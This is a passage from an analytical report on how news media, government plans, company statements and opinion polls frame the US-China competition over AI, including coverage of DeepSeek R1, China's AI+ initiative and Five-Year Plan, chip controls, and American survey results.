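Xie and Jiang then divided the competition articles into those about multinational companies competing in a free market and those about competition over digital technology. No other early study comes closer to isolating the application framing. Market competition made up 47% of the Journal's competition articles and 28% of the Times's. A business newspaper naturally writes more about markets, so readers of different newspapers may get different pictures of the rivalry even if neither newspaper has a policy on it. The remaining articles were about technological competition in general, which is much broader than a race to superintelligence.

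Most of the coverage was neutral in tone (66% in the Times and 83% in the Journal), and positive articles were rare in both. Xie and Jiang argue that even neutral reports carry hidden biases through the choice of subjects. That interpretation may be right, but their counts of tone cannot confirm it.

American writing about China was becoming more hostile during these years, whatever the subject. The 2026 preprint *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* used Gemini to classify more than 100,000 American and Chinese documents from 2001 to 2025. It dates the lasting shift toward adversarial language to March 2018 in Washington, when Trump announced tariffs on Chinese goods, and to May 2019 in Beijing, when the United States restricted sales to Huawei. A 2019 AI story that spoke of a battle with China may therefore have reflected the trade war more than developments in AI.

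The preprint also reports that confrontational American statements predicted a harder Chinese posture later, whereas China's own nationalist rhetoric did not. This is consistent with Samm Sacks's impression that the US Action Plan made life difficult for Chinese advocates of safety rules. But the American statements may not have caused the harder posture, since a new tariff or sanction could produce both.

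### Counts since ChatGPT

All the counts above either stop before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 or are not specifically about AI. Coverage of AI grew enormously after the launch, and Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, found that it became more cautious and even alarmist. They point out that with so many more articles, almost any AI-related subject would have received more space. The number of race stories has therefore very probably risen since 2020, but this does not show whether their share has.

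Much news coverage of AI's harms concerns dangers other than superintelligence. Allaham and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the harms in articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Among American articles that mentioned a harm, 37.3% covered social, economic or environmental damage and 31.1% covered misuse by malicious actors. Only 20.0% covered failures and limitations of AI systems, which include both loss of control and ordinary unreliability. Within that category, right-wing outlets tended to write about extinction and left-wing outlets about chatbots with weak safeguards. China was not among the six countries, and the study has no separate figure for geopolitical races.

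A smaller Swedish study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), did separate long-term risk from short-term risk. Most of the articles in its sample made no central argument about risk. Eleven argued that AI posed a long-term risk, and academics wrote eight of those. After ChatGPT's launch, articles arguing that AI posed a short-term risk increased much faster than those arguing that it posed a long-term one. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) mentions another scheme that sorted AI news into narratives of existential risk, immediate harm to society, a balance of risks, and "effective accelerationism", the belief that AI should advance as fast as possible. Adding a category for products and customers would bring such a scheme close to the missing count of superintelligence and product framings.

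Piper and Pearman's study, published in October 2026, is the largest recent comparison that includes Chinese outlets. It covers 8,924 articles about AI from January 2022 to September 2024, in 12 English-language outlets from North America, China, India and the Middle East, along with 4,000 articles on other subjects. The morals of the North American stories were more often about scepticism, risk, exploitation and greed, while the keywords "competitiveness" and "cooperation" were more typical of the morals of stories from the other regions. This is some evidence against the idea that American journalists are unusually preoccupied with winning, although a keyword for a story's moral doesn't measure how often the story mentions a race.

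The gloom in North American articles about AI mostly reflected the region's negative coverage in general. Piper and Pearman's model gave a North American article about AI a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 12.8–14.7% elsewhere, but the figure for North American articles on other subjects was 40.8%. Once they adjusted for this general negativity, the North American lead in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0.

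The preprint *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) reports that three leading American daily newspapers emphasised everyday uses and present effects of AI over speculative futures. The study was about hype in general, but if the finding also holds for the newspapers' articles on China, the application framing may be more common in the quality press than the talk of a race suggests. Another preprint, *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, analyses 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, a period that includes DeepSeek's breakthrough, but headlines alone seldom show which framing an article uses.

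Some recent headlines are consistent with the study of the three dailies. In July 2026, around the time Kimi K3 came out, the Hoover Institution (2026), a think tank at Stanford University, listed articles on Chinese technology that included "Top American AI Execs Sound Alarm on Chinese Models" from the Wall Street Journal and "Why Silicon Valley Can't Stop Looking Over Its Shoulder at China" from the New York Times. Another Journal headline described wider availability of AI as good for China and "Not Great for OpenAI and Anthropic". These stories are about rivalry between companies and countries, and none of the headlines mentions superintelligence. However, a think tank's reading list is not a representative sample of the news, and the articles themselves may have mentioned superintelligence.

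Coders would have to read whole articles to count the framings properly. For each article, they would record whether it states or implies that the first country to reach some level of AI would keep a lasting lead, and which measure of success it uses, such as test scores or customers. Language models have made this practical for tens of thousands of articles.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek's model R1 is a good test case because journalists could report it either as a national emergency or as a popular product. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Within about a week, the company's free chatbot app was the most downloaded in Apple's American store, and the investor Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 alarmed the United States. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors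 feared developers would need fewer of its chips.

Bulldog Reporter, a public relations trade publication from a media-monitoring company, counted about 70,000 early media mentions of DeepSeek worldwide, more than 63,000 of them on 26 January alone. It also attributed a fall in OpenAI's share price to DeepSeek, although OpenAI's shares were not traded on any stock market, so its figures deserve some caution. If the date is roughly right, the surge came six days after the release. The model had not changed in that time, but the app had become popular and Andreessen had made his comparison. Such reactions may have turned a technical release into world news.

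Four headlines from the following days show how differently outlets presented the event. The responses in the last column are inferences from the headlines, not proposals in the articles.

| Outlet | Headline | Source named in the headline | Response it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Examiner | "DeepSeek arrival: AI's 'Sputnik' moment sends shock waves through Washington" | None | A national effort to catch up or stay ahead |
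| CBS News | "DeepSeek raises national security concerns, U.S. officials say" | US officials | Restrictions on the app |
| Financial Times | "OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model to train competitor" | OpenAI | Better protection for American models |
| CNBC | "DeepSeek AI breakthrough calls for a rethink on Chinese equities, investors say" | Investors | A fresh look at Chinese shares |

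When a headline names a source, it describes a problem from that source's own line of work. Security officials saw a security risk, OpenAI saw a competitor copying its work, and investors saw a reason to trade. None of these concerns depends on a theory of superintelligence. Only the Washington Examiner's *DeepSeek arrival* (2025) used the language of a historic race, and even in the space race, Sputnik did not give the Soviet Union lasting dominance.

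The comparison with Sputnik is also inexact. With Sputnik, the Soviet Union did something the United States had not yet done, while DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched a model OpenAI had already released. Sputnik was a state project, and DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund. The comparison better describes American alarm, which after Sputnik led to the founding of NASA in 1958. RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from a British defence think tank, records commentators who said that the United States had the wrong approach to AI, that chip controls had failed, or that China was "leapfrogging" America. Each claim would call for a different policy.

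CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* said that R1 was not a Sputnik moment, but that the next Chinese breakthrough could be one if Washington did not adapt. It also said that the Chinese government had probably orchestrated the release of several strong models before the Lunar New Year. Competition could also explain the timing, since companies in a crowded market have their own reasons to release models before a long holiday.

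Chinese state media took the opposite line. In a February article about the Sputnik label, China Daily (2025) quoted an answer from DeepSeek's model, which urged people to "stay calm" and put the inclusive nature of technology above "narratives of mere competition". The newspaper acknowledged that the answer was not the company's official position, but gave it "symbolic weight" as a synthesis of online discussion. The answer is weak evidence of what anybody thinks, because developers can train a chatbot to avoid or favour particular views.

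Some journalists tried to report what R1's developers thought. Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for the magazine Rest of World, told CJR, an American journalism review, that DeepSeek's researchers were discussing technical problems with American colleagues on X. They seemed to see R1 as a scientific breakthrough and to be proud to share it. She acknowledged "some sense of nationalism" but thought business and reputation were stronger motives. She also noted that DeepSeek had stockpiled Nvidia chips early and built on American research. These facts weaken the accounts of R1 as a sudden Chinese leap and as a cheap model made without advanced chips.

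A year later the two versions had largely merged. DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026) put "race" in quotation marks and reported both that American companies still dominated the frontier and that cheaper Chinese models were popular around the world. It attributed the shock to "DeepSeek's mobile app", although it was R1's performance and low cost that had frightened investors.

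### Books and films

The best-known popular book on superintelligence from this period is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which was published in September 2025 and reached the New York Times bestseller list. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence would be powerful enough to take over the world but deny that any country could control it. As the title suggests, they think it makes no difference whether China or the United States builds it first. They want an international treaty to stop development, which would have to bind both countries and which governments would uphold by force if necessary. The book could leave a reader as afraid of superintelligence as Aschenbrenner's essays would, but opposed to racing to build it.

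Dan Wang's *Breakneck*, another bestseller, had come out a few weeks earlier. It describes China as an "engineering state" that builds and America as a "lawyerly society" that obstructs, and it covers factories, railways and social control more than AI. The book excerpt that Fortune printed in June 2026 comes closer to framing the rivalry purely as a contest over applications. The "AI 2027" scenario had far fewer readers than a bestselling novel, but US Vice President JD Vance said in a 2025 interview that he had read it, which may matter more for policy than a large readership.

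*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is probably the most prominent recent documentary. It premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2026 and opened in American cinemas that March. Co-director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, interviews critics of AI and the heads of leading laboratories to find out what kind of world his child will live in. That question is the same in China and the US, so he starts with the danger to everyone rather than the contest between the two countries.

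The last two *Mission: Impossible* films had a much larger audience than any of these works. In the 2023 film, governments compete to capture a rogue AI called the Entity, because whoever controls it could control the world. In the 2025 sequel, which took nearly $600 million at the box office, the main threat is the Entity itself. It is seizing the nuclear arsenals of one country after another, and the only sensible response is to destroy it. The films' popularity doesn't show that audiences left with a view on China or on any kind of AI policy.

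### Why newsrooms favour race stories

There is good evidence that journalists depend on people in power for much of their material. Xie and Jiang recorded who was behind the framing of each article. Governments and companies together accounted for 73% of the New York Times articles and 76% of the Wall Street Journal articles, while the general public accounted for about 2% and less than 1%, respectively. Imbrie and colleagues likewise found that the people mentioned most often in framed articles were politicians and technology executives, and that Donald Trump was mentioned most often in articles using the competition frame.

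British newspapers also relied on companies for their AI coverage. In 2018, nearly 60% of their articles on AI were linked to an industry product, initiative or announcement, and 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Reporting tied to product launches is likely to favour the application framing, but it will also include the race framing if the executive launching the product talks about beating China.

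*International AI Narratives Research* (Stone, 2024), prepared for a talk, analysed 300,000 words from politicians, officials, companies, academics, campaigners and the public in the EU, the UK and the US. Industry speakers kept returning to the image of a race, while campaigners and academics used many different images. Stone thinks the industry's consistency is deliberate. He was advising campaigners on how to win the argument, and his material came largely from committee meetings and social media comments, not from news. Even so, consistent sources would make a reporter's work easier, since a metaphor that everyone in the industry repeats needs no explanation.

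Reporters also have limited access to China. Zhou told CJR that foreign outlets find it very hard to get journalist visas and that Chinese citizens are usually not allowed to work for them as correspondents inside the country, so reporters like her cover Chinese companies by phone and from social media. Chinese entrepreneurs are reluctant to talk because they expect that "whatever they say becomes part of a US-China story". When they stay silent, American officials and investors are left to explain what the Chinese companies want, and the resulting articles confirm the entrepreneurs' fears. Zhou's account of her own work is credible, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

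The explanation that rankings appeal to reporters is more conjectural. A new model at the top of a leaderboard gives a reporter an event with a date, a winner and a number that fit in a headline. Research on elections has long shown that political reporters devote much of their coverage to who is ahead, and AI reporters may have the same habit. However, leaderboards compare existing products, so their appeal would explain why journalists write about a race, but not why any of them write about a race to superintelligence.

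Conflict between great powers may also attract readers. In 1965 Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge proposed that events are more likely to become news if they are negative or involve powerful nations or famous people, and a contest between Trump's America and Xi's China meets all of these conditions. News sites that test headlines could check whether "race" attracts more clicks than "adoption", but no such results for AI stories appear to be public. Of these conditions, Piper and Pearman's figures support only negativity, and they suggest that North American newsrooms favor it in all their coverage.

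*Disappointment or hype?* found that coverage in three American dailies was more positive when the only sources were developers or vendors discussing their own AI tools.

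## What the two countries are doing

Chinese policy documents support the contrast some reporters draw between a US pursuing superintelligence and a China building useful products. What companies in both countries say, buy and sell supports it less.

### What Beijing's plans contain

The AI+ initiative is good evidence for the contrast, because its text never mentions AGI. The State Council (2025) sent it to every province and ministry that August, with instructions for science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The instructions go into some detail, from crop breeding and care for the elderly to course credit for students who contribute to open-source projects. The initiative aims for the "penetration rate" of AI agents and smart devices, such as phones, cars and robots, to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The State Council did not define this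 rate, so a phone whose owner never uses its assistant might count.

Some of China's policies would also suit a country that wanted AGI. A State Council directive supports "multi-path technology exploration", new model architectures and faster progress on "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. The South China Morning Post noted that the directive stops short of pursuing AGI, but took its emphasis on foundational capabilities as a sign of ambitions well beyond immediate applications.

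The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, mentions AGI in half a sentence. In EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a translation from a project on Chinese legal reform, the government promises to encourage several kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". It commits only to feasibility studies on very large computing clusters. The government's work report, which covers a single year, did not mention AGI. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists, the writer Johanna Costigan infers that Beijing sees AGI as a longer-term goal, important enough for the five-year plan but not pressing enough for the one-year report.

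How much the half-sentence means depends partly on the translation. The Chinese term can simply mean AI with many uses, as The Economist pointed out, and Costigan translates it as "general-purpose AI". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter analysis, uses "AGI" but warns that the Chinese term need not have the same connotations. However, Xinhua, China's state news agency, used "artificial general intelligence" in its own English report, *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). If the planners meant only AI with many uses, they would also have little left to explore, since chatbots already fit that description. They probably meant something more capable than today's models, though not necessarily superhuman.

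The wording is cautious in any translation. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* suggests two reasons: Beijing may doubt that scaling up current models is the only route to more general AI, or it may not want to tie national strategy to a contested concept. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing is prioritizing broad deployment, not just the frontier.

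Beijing is interested in applications, but it also takes the rivalry seriously. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told DigiChina that the Chinese plan has striking similarities to the American AI Action Plan, since both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to speed up its development. Chinese planners write of "fierce international competition" and use military metaphors about storming fortified positions. They also promise "extraordinary measures" to make China a world leader in AI and other technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Chorzempa thinks the two plans differ most over the role of the state. Washington mainly wants to remove obstacles for companies, while Beijing wants to build up domestic suppliers of everything AI needs.

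### Money and computing power

American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese companies do. Kyle Chan reported in a Brookings article that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, and he cited a projection that American spending on AI computing infrastructure would exceed $2.8 trillion by 2029. *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) estimates that American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%.

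Spending on this scale could come from a country racing to superintelligence or from one with a great many customers for AI products. Companies can use the same data centre to train a larger model or to answer users' requests. To tell which goal the spending serves, an outsider would need to know how much of the computing power goes to research and how much to customers, which companies seldom publish.

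Whether a government concentrates its country's chips in one laboratory is a better test of its intentions. Suppose five American companies shared the 70% equally, giving each 14% of the world's total, and ten Chinese companies shared the 10%, giving each 1%. If the Chinese government gave all the Chinese companies' chips to one laboratory, that laboratory would have 10% of the world's total, which is still less than each American company has but ten times what any Chinese company had before. A government that thought the first superintelligence would decide the rivalry would have a strong reason to do this. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of such a project.

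Beijing does want to pool computing power across data centres. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told DigiChina that the Five-Year Plan provides for a national network that sends computing jobs to underused data centres. Local governments had built many data centres without regard for demand, and state-owned companies often run their own small ones, which compete for the same scarce chips. The network should reduce this waste. It would do little to help train a frontier model, which needs a huge number of chips working closely together, but it would help Beijing find spare capacity if it ever decided to concentrate its resources.

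### The case that China is not racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the story of the race "The Most Dangerous Fiction" in the title of a chapter published in 2026. The fiction is the claim, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and wants to turn it into "lasting geopolitical dominance". The two countries could still be competing over AI even if this claim were false. A Chinese company's ambition to build AGI would not be enough to prove the claim, because it is about what the country as a whole is trying to do.

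In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that most of the influential policy advisers in China see current AI as a promising but probably inadequate step towards AGI. They add that it is unclear whether China's top leaders want AGI as it is commonly defined. They conclude that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it.

China's support for open-weight models is further evidence that it is not seeking sole control of a decisive technology, since a government with that aim would have little reason to encourage companies to give away their best models. Rendall and colleagues also note that neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race have appeared so far. But support for open models is weaker evidence when it comes from a country that is behind, because free models help it win users and undercut the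 leader's prices. Chorzempa points out that the Five-Year Plan leaves laboratories such as Alibaba's free to become more closed.

Kyle Chan thinks Chinese companies are in several races at once, over efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Efficiency here means getting more out of each chip. One method is quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely. A trillion parameters take up two terabytes of memory at 16 bits each but only half a terabyte at 4 bits, so the model needs far fewer chips to run. Other methods reduce computation by using only part of the model for each word, or by comparing each word with only some of the preceding text.

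Chan gives China a sizable advantage in putting AI into physical machines, because its companies can build the hardware cheaply and in large numbers. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang told DigiChina that robotaxis had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities, while commercial services operated in only six American cities, although American companies had started experimenting years earlier. She credits Chinese regulators, who set up trial zones and then worked out the rules on liability and insurance. China gained this lead by deploying the technology, which did not require a better chatbot.

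### AGI as a Chinese goal

Chan mentions two exceptions to his account: DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who both talk about AGI. They are large exceptions, because Liang's company caused the panic of January 2025 and Alibaba makes the Qwen models, which by early 2026 were the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, according to DW. In September 2025, Wu told Alibaba's annual cloud conference that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence that could improve itself. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News headline from the following month, "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, also names AGI as its goal.

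Costigan argues that Chinese officials allow companies to pursue AGI, and founders to say so in public, but have signalled that AGI should not become the country's only approach to AI. If she is right, Liang and Wu are acting within Chinese policy, even though their goal is not part of the AI+ initiative.

Eric Schmidt and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, criticised the United States for focusing narrowly on AGI and praised China for applying AI throughout society. In a reply, CSET agreed that pursuing AGI through large language models was distracting American companies from practical applications and other kinds of research. But it denied that China had "de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". By its account, China is investing in several routes to AGI at once: large models like DeepSeek's, AI that imitates features of the brain, systems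 that connect brains to computers, and "embodied" AI, which acts in the physical world through a robot or another device.

Several leading Chinese scientists consider embodied AI the most likely route to an early form of AGI, including Zhang Yaqin, the former Baidu president whom The Economist quoted on China's emphasis on practical applications. The argument is that a language model learns about the world from text, whereas a robot can try something and see what happens. Robots can keep producing new data this way and share what they learn with each other. If this works, commercial robots, such as those that pack boxes in warehouses, will also serve as experiments toward AGI.

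That possibility undermines the usual contrast, because no one can then sort China's spending into practical AI and AGI. It also makes CSET's claim hard to test. Labour shortages and a large manufacturing industry give the government good reasons to pay for robots even if they never lead to AGI. The AI+ initiative covers brain-computer interfaces in a passage on new consumer products, with no mention of general intelligence. No one has shown that millions of hours of packing boxes would teach a machine much about law or physics. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the German think tank MERICS, Arcesati expected the planners to bet heavily on robots and warned that embracing AI so completely did not guarantee success.

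CSET's evidence shows that Chinese scientists and institutions want AGI and are working on it, but it does not show that their government expects AGI soon or plans to dominate the world with it. Ó hÉigeartaigh could accept nearly everything in CSET's reply and still call the race a fiction. The two sides disagree more directly about priorities. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that China's leaders have not yet made AGI a national priority, while CSET describes a pursuit backed by national resources. CSET's reply does not break down state research funding by route, which would help settle this disagreement.

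### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models vary partly because they measure different things. In an invented example, the leading American model scores 60 on a test in September, and models from two other American companies score 58 and 55. A new Chinese model scores 56, a level the leading company first reached in May. Reporters could correctly write that the Chinese company is in third place, that its model is 7% behind, or that China trails by four months.

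Kimi K3's third place in July 2026 was a ranking, while Graylin's estimate of two or three months was a gap in time. A gap in time also depends on which companies are compared. Chan writes that DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning and on tasks for AI agents. V3.2 came out in December 2025, GPT-5 that August and Gemini 3 in November, so DeepSeek was about four months behind OpenAI and a few weeks behind Google. Vals AI's later ranking, which put M4 in 15th place, is less favorable to China.

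The gap is also smaller on easy tasks than on hard ones. The difference between the best American and Chinese models is "already marginal" for drafting text, translating documents or answering customers' questions, according to the Foreign Affairs article. These tasks are what matter to most buyers, so Chinese companies can be nearly even in the contest over products while still trailing at the frontier. In a race to superintelligence, a lead on hard tasks would matter more, especially in AI research.

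Some of China's progress may depend on American progress. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar cases. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of China's progress, since Chinese laboratories also publish real innovations that American AI leaders recognise. A company that relied on distillation could stay close to the leader but not overtake it, because it would need a better model to learn from. A narrow gap today is therefore weak evidence that China is about to take the lead.

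### American companies in both framings

Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that OpenAI was "before anything else" a superintelligence research company, though hundreds of millions of people know it as the maker of a chatbot that helps with homework and emails. OpenAI's charter connects the two by defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". By that definition, achieving the company's goal would also mean building a product that many employers would pay for.

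Meta similarly named its AI division Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg promised everyone a "personal superintelligence", which he expected people to use through devices such as smart glasses. Anthropic sells coding tools to businesses, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, predicted in January 2026 that an equivalent of AGI could arrive within 12 to 24 months. The following month Altman called AGI "a near-term thing". Costigan, who reports both forecasts, notes that markets react to such remarks, which gives the companies a commercial reason to talk about AGI whether or not it is close.

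Selling products helps these companies pay for research on more powerful models, which are in turn easier to sell. Their choices show which aim they put first only when the two conflict. A company short of chips has to choose between running experiments and serving paying customers, and a company with a strong new model can sell it or keep it for its own research. The same test would work for Alibaba, which talks about superintelligence and earns its money from online shopping and cloud services.

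The mood seems to differ between the two countries. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told DW that a visitor to San Francisco can't help noticing a belief that ever more capable models will transform society and bring geopolitical benefits. In Chinese technology centres like Beijing and Shenzhen, he finds more excitement about using AI "as it is today". Singer specialises in Chinese AI, so his impression deserves some weight, but he is describing what people talk about, which can change, as Wu's speech shows.

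### Choice or chip limits

China's emphasis on applications could be a strategy or simply the best its companies can do without enough chips. Chan thinks both policy and necessity play a part. The chip limits could push companies towards applications because Chinese chips are better at running models for customers than at training new frontier models. DW reports that in DeepSeek's tests, a Huawei Ascend 910 chip had 60% of the performance of Nvidia's older H100 on jobs such as generating text, but that Chinese chips still fell far short on training.

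The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it. According to the newsletter analysis of the Five-Year Plan, the previous plan, for 2021–25, treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research. American chip controls began in October 2022, and the new plan is about deployment. But ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the controls, so officials writing the new plan also had far more AI to deploy.

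Other reasons for the emphasis are unrelated to China's access to chips. Singer says youth unemployment and weak consumer demand are driving Chinese policymakers, who believe AI in the physical world will help solve such problems.

The two explanations make different predictions about what would happen if the limits eased.

| | If the emphasis is a choice | If it results from chip limits |
|---|---|---|
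| Extra chips | Mostly serve customers and industry | Mostly go into larger training runs |
| Official plans | Still centre on adoption | Give more space to AGI and very large clusters |
| Work on efficiency | Continues, because it keeps prices low | Becomes less urgent |
| Spending on data centres | Follows demand for products | Rises towards American levels as fast as companies can pay |

In December 2025, the Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers. DW reports that Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and other companies ordered more than two million of them, worth over $50 billion. Chinese customs officials were then instructed to tell companies not to buy the chips. Chan says Beijing limited the imports to protect its own chip industry.

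The orders show that a lack of chips was holding the companies back, though they don't reveal whether the companies wanted to train larger models or serve more customers. The government chose to do without computing power it could have had. That would be a strange decision for leaders who expected the first superintelligence to arrive within a year or two and rule the world. It would make sense for leaders who expected either a long commercial contest or a decisive race in the 2030s that they did not want to enter with chips Washington could cut off.

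The effects of the chip limits may also outlast the limits themselves. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management told DigiChina that China's finance ministry had proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and that subsidies had reportedly halved power costs for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips because public-sector customers in effect required it. Companies that have invested in domestic chips might stay with them after the limits ease, and the chipmakers would have good reason to ask for continued protection.

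### Whether race talk fulfils itself

Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it "may feel compelled" to do so if the story of a race takes hold. American talk of a race would then be a self-fulfilling prophecy. They argue this but do not test it.

For American talk of a race to superintelligence to be a self-fulfilling prophecy, Chinese leaders would have to notice it, conclude that the United States was seeking a decisive lead, and turn towards AGI for that reason. Good evidence of this would be speeches or internal papers in which officials cited American statements as a reason for a new AGI programme. So would a change in behaviour soon after such statements, for instance if the Chinese government gave one laboratory most of the country's chips, imposed secrecy on researchers or stopped companies from publishing their models. Researchers would also have to rule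 out other causes, such as improvements in the technology.

There is little evidence so far that American talk of a race has pushed China into one. The White House published *Winning the Race* in July 2025, and the State Council issued the AI+ initiative a month later without mentioning AGI, though it had probably written most of the initiative before the American plan came out. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does include half a sentence on AGI. That could be a response to the American rhetoric, but Chinese models had also improved a great deal by then, and the wording is too cautious for a country that feels it has to race. Beijing's refusal of the H200 chips also suggests that it doesn't feel this pressure.

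The prophecy gets some support from the remark Samm Sacks reported from Shanghai about the Action Plan's effect on Chinese advocates of safety rules. The preprint *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* also gives it some support, finding that confrontational American statements predicted a harder Chinese posture. But the remark is about safety rules and the preprint is about US-China relations in general, so neither shows that China has turned towards AGI.

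American actions have had a clearer effect on China than American words. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society told DigiChina that China's previous Five-Year Plan predated the broad chip controls, and that the new one is much more explicit about breaking bottlenecks and controlling critical technologies. The controls, which the belief in a race helped to justify, are a likely cause of this change. They have intensified the rivalry over chips, but that does not mean they have started a Chinese race to superintelligence.

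A race could also sustain itself regardless of rhetoric, even if nobody in Beijing believed in superintelligence. Writers in Lawfare point out that knowledge about AI leaks quickly because rivals copy, distil and reverse-engineer each other's work, so a country that races ahead often speeds up its competitors. If American companies hurry because they fear China, and Chinese companies learn from the results, the gap stays narrow and the fear seems justified.

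Researchers could test this more directly by using the preprint's method of classifying documents with a language model on AI policy documents. They could check whether Chinese officials write more about AGI in the months after American leaders talk of winning a race, and whether the pattern remains after accounting for new chip controls and new models.

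## What surveys say about the race and regulation

Most Americans see AI as a competition their country must win, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). In an April 2026 Change Research poll, most registered voters wanted stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). The two results are compatible because RAND asked how much a lead matters, while Change Research asked whether people would give up stricter rules to keep it.

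Pollsters, like the industry's lobbyists, rarely say what leading in AI means. Most of the surveys therefore measure support for competing with China in general, and cannot show whether people have in mind a race to superintelligence or a contest over useful products.

### How important Americans say a lead is

RAND surveyed 2,000 adults in spring 2025, at its own expense. It asked how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI development and use, on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Of the respondents, 72% gave at least a 6, and 37% gave a 10. When RAND asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, the answers were almost identical, with 72% at 6 or above and 38% at 10.

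In June 2026, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked 3,488 adults how important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. It found that 43% considered this extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026).

RAND's 72% and Pew's 43%, from surveys a little over a year apart, do not establish a trend because the questions and answer scales differed. RAND's figure includes people who answered 6 out of 10, which is barely above the midpoint. They might well have told Pew that a lead was "somewhat important", an answer Pew's 43% excludes. If those who said "somewhat" count as supporters, Pew's figure is 77% and support has risen. If only a 9 or 10 counts in RAND's survey, its figure is 44.5% and support has hardly changed. Unlike RAND's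 question, Pew's did not mention the use of AI or the national interest.

Other questions that asked only about importance also produced high figures. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). In March 2025, 65% of voters called trying to preserve the American lead over China a worthwhile goal (Change Research, *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, 2025). These questions are easy to agree with because respondents can call a goal worthwhile without giving anything up for it.

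The choice of cut-off also affects how worried the public appears. Verasight's *A majority worry about other nations winning the AI race* (2025) reports a survey of 1,509 people that summer, in which 60% were at least somewhat concerned about foreign nations winning. Only 33% were very or extremely concerned, and 30% were not concerned at all. A headline saying most Americans were at most somewhat worried would have been equally accurate.

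### When pollsters list other goals

An Associated Press-NORC poll from October 2026 asked Americans to rate several goals for the government's AI policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About 8 in 10 said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting the country's workers. Most also rated limiting environmental harm and growing the economy highly. About half gave promoting innovation a high rating, and slightly fewer gave one to competing with China.

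Competition with China was rated about as important in this list as in Pew's question, which asked about it alone, so the list doesn't seem to have made people care less about China. Comparing the ratings shows that many of them care more about other goals. Respondents did not have to choose between goals, however, and could rate every one as extremely important.

*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, March 2026) reports on a poll with a similar ranking. More respondents supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than believed that America needs to lead China in technology. The poll was commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations. Its members include musicians, writers and actors whose work AI companies may copy or replace, so it has an interest in showing that copyright is popular. AP-NORC, which has no such interest,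 had a similar finding on guardrails.

The pattern may extend beyond the United States. The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the United States, and just over a third named AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of rivalries between countries (GZERO Media, 2026). Concern about AI development can include concern about what a rival country will do with it.

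### Choosing between rules and a lead

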